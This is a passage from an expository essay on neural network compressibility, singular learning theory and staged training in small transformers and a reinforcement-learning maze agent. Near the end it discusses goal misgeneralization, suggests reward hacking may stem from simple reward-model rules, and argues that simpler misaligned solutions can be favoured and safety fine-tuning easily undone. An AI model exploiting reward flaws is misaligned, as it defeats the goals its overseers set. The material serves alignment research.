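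The number of units left is the rank. In the example, all three units fall into one group, and their outgoing weights sum to 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the rank is 1. If the third unit's outgoing weight were 5, the sum would be zero, the network would output a constant, and the rank would be 0.

A slight change in the weights can raise the rank from 1 to 3. Suppose the incoming weights are 1, 1.02 and −0.99 instead of 1, 1 and −1. No two units match any longer, so the parameter is irreducible and has only 48 isolated equivalents. Yet the network's output differs from 4 tanh(x) by less than 0.04 at every input, so for practical purposes it is still a one-unit network.

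Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the *proximate rank*, the lowest rank you can reach by changing each number in the parameter by at most ε. With ε = 0.015, you can move all three incoming weights to 1.005 or −1.005, so the proximate rank is 1. With ε = 0.01, you can't give all three the same absolute value, and the proximate rank is 2. If ε is at least the size of the largest weight or bias, you can set everything to zero, so the proximate rank is 0.

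Networks that compute the same function can also have different proximate ranks. Suppose ε = 1 and a network's first unit is (2, 2, 0) and its second is blank. You can change the units to (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which cancel, so the proximate rank is 0. If the second unit is (0, 5, 0) instead, the function is the same, but the proximate rank is 1. The units can no longer cancel, because the second unit's incoming weight can go no lower than 4 and the first unit's no higher than 3. Equivalent networks can differ in proximate rank only if they are reducible.

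Computing the proximate rank is much harder than computing the rank. Farrugia-Roberts gives a simple method that goes through the units in order and puts each one in an existing group if it lies within ε of the group's first member. The method is fast but may find too many groups. In the example with ε = 0.015, it finds two, whatever the order of the units, because 1.02 is too far from both 1 and 0.99. One group would be enough, since all three units lie within ε of the midpoint between 0.99 and 1.02.

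No fast method can avoid such mistakes in every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This follows from Farrugia-Roberts's proof that deciding whether a parameter's proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem with quickly checkable solutions.

The proof starts with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It converts the formula into points in the plane that trace out a circuit. A certain number of equal squares can cover these points if and only if such an assignment exists. Each point (b, c) then becomes a hidden unit with incoming weight b and bias c. The construction keeps these numbers, and the outgoing weights, far enough above zero that no unit can vanish or cancel another. The only way to lower the rank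 is therefore to merge units, which is possible if one square covers their points. A fast way to decide the proximate rank would thus solve satisfiability quickly too.

Farrugia-Roberts proves that the problem is still NP-complete without biases, using the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total. Removing the biases puts the points on a line, where they are easy to cover, but it can still be hard to work out which units to group so that their outgoing weights cancel.

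These proofs concern the worst case and rely on parameters constructed to make the problem hard. Grouping data points into clusters is also NP-hard in general, but simple methods often do it well in practice. The simple method for proximate rank is useful for the same reason. If it finds few groups, a highly compressible parameter is certainly nearby, though there may also be one nearby when it finds many.

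### Does training lead to reducible parameters?

One objection is that a random parameter has zero probability of being reducible. Farrugia-Roberts (2024), in *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*, describes the parameters of at most a given rank as a union of linear subspaces. In the three-unit network, for example, setting b₂ = b₃ = 0 reduces the rank to at most 1. This leaves eight of the ten numbers free, but an eight-dimensional subspace has no volume in a ten-dimensional space.

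Farrugia-Roberts replies that learning does not choose parameters at random, and that it may favour reducible ones because they are simple solutions. But Şimşek and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, units that start with different weights never reach exactly the same weights in finite time. Training can only approach a point where two units have the same weights. The second half of the reply, that nearby parameters compute similar functions, is therefore more important, and it applies only if training ends up close to reducible parameters.

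There is some evidence that trained networks have redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts cites 2021 work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs. They could remove or merge these units without much effect on performance, using operations very like Sussmann's. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a broader tendency for units in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. The strength of this tendency depends on the training method and its settings.

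*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) gives an example, following 200 hidden units as they learn to fit four data points. The units use ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, and the sizes of the units' weights levelled off around epoch 16,000. After that, the directions of the weights within two groups kept converging, with the spread shrinking roughly exponentially. ReLU units that point in the same direction can be merged into one, so the network was approaching a much smaller network without ever reaching it. The reply depends on this behaviour, but the example shows it in a network about as simple as the ones in the theory.

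Some compression methods depend on the same kind of similarity. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) sorts the units of a trained network into clusters and replaces each cluster with a single unit. One version needs no data and compares only the units' weights and biases, including the outgoing weights because they helped to identify similar units in preliminary experiments. Under Sussmann's conditions, two units can merge whatever their outgoing weights are, so the method's clusters do not exactly match the groups in the theory.

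Successfully compressing a network does not show that its parameter is close to a reducible one. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) prunes trained networks of different widths to uncover their "true" size. But a pruned network often has to match the original only on certain inputs, whereas rank concerns all inputs. Very different parameters can also compute similar functions. In 2023 Farrugia-Roberts left open how much of the compressibility seen in practice comes from closeness to reducible parameters.

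The other objection is that a single layer of tanh units is too simple. Farrugia-Roberts accepts that it is far from modern networks but points out that the first three conditions apply to any feed-forward layer, since units with zero, constant or proportional outputs are redundant in any such layer. Only the fourth condition depends on the symmetry of tanh. The algorithm would therefore still find some of the redundancy in a larger network, and its paths would still preserve the function.

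Larger networks also have kinds of redundancy that the theory leaves out. In a transformer's attention layers, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so you can change one and compensate in the other. With ReLU, you can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function. Neither change requires a spare unit. Even typical parameters in these networks have continuous families of equivalents, so degeneracy is more common than in the tanh network, but it doesn't always mean that a parameter is reducible, that is, that a smaller network could compute the same function. The tanh network is a special case in which degeneracy and reducibility coincide, and Farrugia-Roberts calls for a catalogue of the other kinds of redundancy. Reducible parameters are also a source of the singularities that give singular learning theory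 its name.

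## Singular learning theory, stages of training and the case for alignment

A reducible parameter belongs to a continuous family of parameters that compute the same function, so functions that a smaller network could compute take up more room in parameter space. According to SLT, this extra room can lead a learner to a simple solution even when a more accurate one exists. Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameters instead of picking one. Farrugia-Roberts and co-authors have tested whether networks trained by gradient descent behave similarly.

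### Accuracy against complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each parameter before any data arrive. After n samples, it multiplies the prior by exp(−nL), where L is the parameter's average loss on those samples, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. A region of parameter space can have a high posterior probability because its best parameters fit the data very well, or because many of its parameters fit fairly well.

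The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. If the loss rises as w² in some direction, the region's width in that direction is proportional to ε^(1/2), which adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds only 1/4, and a completely flat one adds nothing. Measures based on curvature don't distinguish the last two cases, because both have zero curvature at the minimum.

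With n samples, parameters whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have little weight. The total weight of a region is therefore about exp(−nL) × (1/n)^λ, where L is now the loss at its minimum. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Because n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

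Suppose solution A has a loss 0.1 higher than solution B, but an LLC that is lower by 10. Then

F(A) − F(B) = 0.1n − 10 log n

which is zero when n / log n = 100, or n ≈ 647. If the terms that the formula leaves out are the same for both, A is about 50 times as probable as B at n = 600, and B is about 90 times as probable as A at n = 700. The learner sees only a little more data, but its favoured solution changes completely.

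### Stages in two transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes during ordinary training. They first released the paper as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* and published the final version in 2025. Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages. Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text and helped with the code and settings for one of the two experiments.

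One of their transformers is a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns to do linear regression on examples in its input. Each input contains pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weights, called the *task*, are hidden and differ between inputs. To predict the next y, the transformer must infer the task from the earlier pairs.

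To estimate the LLC at a point in training, a program starts from the current parameter and takes small, noisy steps that favour low loss and stay close to the start. The estimate is proportional to the average loss along the way minus the starting loss. In a degenerate region, the program easily finds other parameters with low loss, so the estimate is low. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimates over training, put a boundary wherever it levelled off, and looked for changes in the network between the boundaries.

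| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and common phrases |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit forms |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction circuit is completed |
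| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the task from the examples |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights fall to zero |
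| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The *induction circuit* lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early, one part of the circuit records that "Lovelace" came after "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, another part finds this record and predicts "Lovelace". The two parts began to exchange information in the second stage, before the researchers could detect any change in the model's outputs or in what it attended to.

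Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries without using these measures of behaviour and structure, which makes the matches more convincing. But they then searched for changes to match the stages, and a long enough search will probably find some change in any long stretch of training. Training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages. In the regression model, measures based on curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and leave showing that changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour to future work.

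The stages in which the LLC fell are hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account. In the regression model, the output came to depend on only a few internal signals, and many parameters therefore stopped mattering. The researchers think this explains part of the fall. But the loss fell in these stages too. A solution that is both simpler and more accurate has lower free energy at every n, so the free energy formula cannot explain why training reached it so late. The delay must depend at least partly on how gradient descent moves through parameter space.

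In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps each and found that their predictions improved along with their internal representations. This is only a correlation. In a single run of 100 million steps, the representations eventually moved away from the theoretical ideal.

### Memorising tasks or learning a general method

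The tradeoff is easier to see in a regression transformer with two known solutions. When trained on a fixed set of tasks, the transformer can memorise them and work out which one best fits the examples, or it can learn *ridge regression*, a standard method that also works for new tasks. Memorising gives a lower training loss but has a higher estimated LLC. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), including Farrugia-Roberts, found that training first approached ridge regression and then moved on to memorising. The free energy formula predicts this order if more training steps act like more data.

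In earlier work by Allan Raventós and colleagues, transformers memorised the tasks when there were few of them and learned ridge regression when there were many. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026), which Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote, tested what happens if the tasks also change during training. In one version every task drifted a little at each step, and in the other the researchers replaced tasks at random times. Both kinds of change lowered the number of tasks needed for transformers to learn ridge regression instead of memorising. With 32 tasks, for example, a transformer memorised them if they stayed fixed or drifted slowly, but moved towards ridge regression if they drifted faster. When there were very few tasks and they changed very fast, training became unstable.

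It isn't clear why changing the tasks favours the general method. The number of different tasks the transformer has seen recently may matter, or gradient descent may keep reinforcing a method that continues to work, while it has to keep relearning memorised tasks. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, so that the current tasks keep changing but the total number stays limited.

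### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues, including Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret. Here n is the number of episodes the agent has learned from. The agent generates these episodes using policies that change as it learns, so the theory reweights each episode by how likely the policy being evaluated would be to produce it.

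They tested the theory in the simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, which has walls only around the edge. With probability 0.6 the cheese could be anywhere, and otherwise it was in the top left corner. The small number of possible states allowed the researchers to calculate the regret exactly. Training typically went through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. The mean LLC estimate was 28.
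2. It took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it could. The mean was 126.
3. It went straight to the cheese. The mean was 329.

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The order also depended on the settings. When the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99, the mouse skipped the second phase.

In the third phase the estimated LLC drifted down in every run, although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC therefore depends on both a network's behaviour and how the network implements it.

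The proof assumes that no episode can turn out better than the best average return from its starting position, which is true in a maze without chance events but not in many real environments. For suboptimal solutions, such as the corner-seeking policy in this experiment, it also requires a technical condition that researchers must check case by case.

A designer who stopped training in the second phase would have a mouse that seeks the corner, even though the reward was correct and the cheese could be anywhere in most of the mazes. More training fixes this kind of goal misgeneralization. The paper suggests that reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, could have a similar origin. A reward model trained on human judgements might learn that longer answers are better, because that rule is simpler than a full account of quality and fits the judgements nearly as well.

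### The argument for a theory of alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that these dynamics make a theory of training necessary for alignment. They start from the premise that networks with equal training performance can generalise differently. Their argument requires only some cases of this, which the regression transformers and the mouse provide. It is much less certain how often large models have such alternative solutions and how dangerous those are.

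They conclude from this premise that testing alone cannot assure safety. One objection is that developers have built today's models with almost no theory of this kind, and may be able to align future ones the same way. They reply that engineers improved steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and that safety then required an understanding of thermodynamics. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory before AI systems operate in extreme conditions. It is less encouraging about whether the theory will arrive in time, since engineers had been building engines for a long time before they had thermodynamics.

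The next premise is that most alignment methods change what a model learns from. Developers fine-tune models on examples of good behaviour, or train them on human preferences, and hope that suitable internal structure results. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that further training can easily undo safety fine-tuning, which suggests that it makes only shallow changes. Critics may object that understanding how data shapes structure is intractable, and that effort should go into guardrails and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. Guardrails could reduce the harm from a model that nobody fully understands, so the argument shows that understanding would be valuable but not that every route to safety requires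 it.

In this argument, SLT is a reason why even perfect data might not be enough. Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, but a simpler, misaligned one has only slightly higher loss. The misaligned solution can then have a higher posterior probability until n is large enough. In the earlier example, the switch came at about 650 samples because the loss gap was large. If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, the gap might be one millionth. With the same LLC difference of 10, the switch would then come at about 190 million samples, and a larger difference in complexity would delay it further. Compressing a model to run on a phone could worsen the problem, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

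### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

This argument applies to real networks only if gradient descent makes a similar tradeoff, and nobody has proved that it does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the most probable parameters, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship an open challenge. The evidence for a connection comes from experiments. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, went through sudden transitions under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The transient ridge solution and the mouse's stages of training are also consistent with a connection.

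The experiments with changing tasks are evidence against a close correspondence. A Bayesian learner that updates on samples one at a time reaches the same posterior whatever order they come in. Over a long enough run, drifting tasks cover the same range as an unlimited supply of new ones, so such a learner should settle on ridge regression. But the transformers trained on slowly drifting tasks kept memorising the current tasks for hundreds of thousands of steps. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues therefore reject this Bayesian model as an explanation for their results. A similar tradeoff might still hold over recent data, but n would no longer be the total number of samples.

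Some explanations of stages do not involve a posterior. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how a transformer learns to predict line breaks by counting characters. During a sudden transition in training, the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction and the attention weights changed along only a few directions. Both are signs of a network escaping from a saddle. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition. We would expect stages under either account, so observing them does little to decide between the two. Predicting when a transition will happen would be a better test of SLT.

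### How far can the LLC be trusted?

SLT defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but the experiments estimate it throughout training, when the network may not be at one. Hoogland and colleagues reply that earlier studies got reliable results this way, and that their own estimates were stable as long as the program stayed close enough to its starting point. Individual values can still vary a lot. In the third phase of the mouse experiment, the mean was 329 and the standard deviation 85. The differences between phases are clear despite this variation, but small changes within a single run warrant more caution.

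Another difficulty is that the free energy formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, argues that the errors with realistic amounts of data could be enormous in networks with many parameters, and objects that the theory requires exact singularities. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², the formal LLC is 1/2, because w² dominates very close to the minimum. But until there are roughly 100 million data points, w⁴ matters more and the posterior behaves as if the LLC were about 1/4. The nearly redundant units that Farrugia-Roberts studied raise the same problem. LLC estimates partly avoid it by measuring degeneracy at a finite scale, but then the theorem about the limit no longer guarantees what they mean.

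The networks in these experiments are also tiny by current standards. Even the 3-million-parameter language model has only two layers, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network. Later work therefore estimates the LLC for separate parts of a network, and has used these estimates to follow how attention heads take on different roles. That may help with larger models, but it doesn't show that the stages found in small models will look the same in larger ones.

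### Does a low LLC mean good generalisation?

Joar Skalse, who worked with Farrugia-Roberts on reward learning, has questioned whether SLT is important. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) focused on whether the theory explains why networks generalise. A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular network and data distribution. Explaining good performance on new data also requires knowing why solutions that are simple in this sense tend to be the right ones.

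Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, granted in a comment that SLT does not yet cover everything people want explained. But he considered Skalse's preferred alternative explanation part of the same subject, since it too concerns learning in singular models. Another commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* accepted that several points lacked a satisfactory mathematical treatment, but felt that SLT had removed most of the mystery. This commenter also noted that one of Watanabe's measures of generalisation error depends on the singular fluctuation as well as the learning coefficient.

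The experiments support Skalse's doubt in one respect, which is that a low LLC is not in itself a sign of safety. Among the regression transformers with a fixed set of tasks, the solution with the lower LLC worked on new tasks, whereas for the mouse, the solution with the lower LLC ignored the cheese. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model became less robust to unusual inputs when its LLC fell late in training.

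Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that simple solutions may be misaligned, so they need a way to predict which solution a given set of data will produce, and preferably to change it. One attempt is *patterning*, which Wang and Murfet introduced in 2026. It measures how small changes in the training data would alter the geometry around a network's current parameter, and uses the results to choose data that favour a desired behaviour. Elliott and colleagues propose extending it to reinforcement learning, where designers could adjust the reward or the mix of starting positions.
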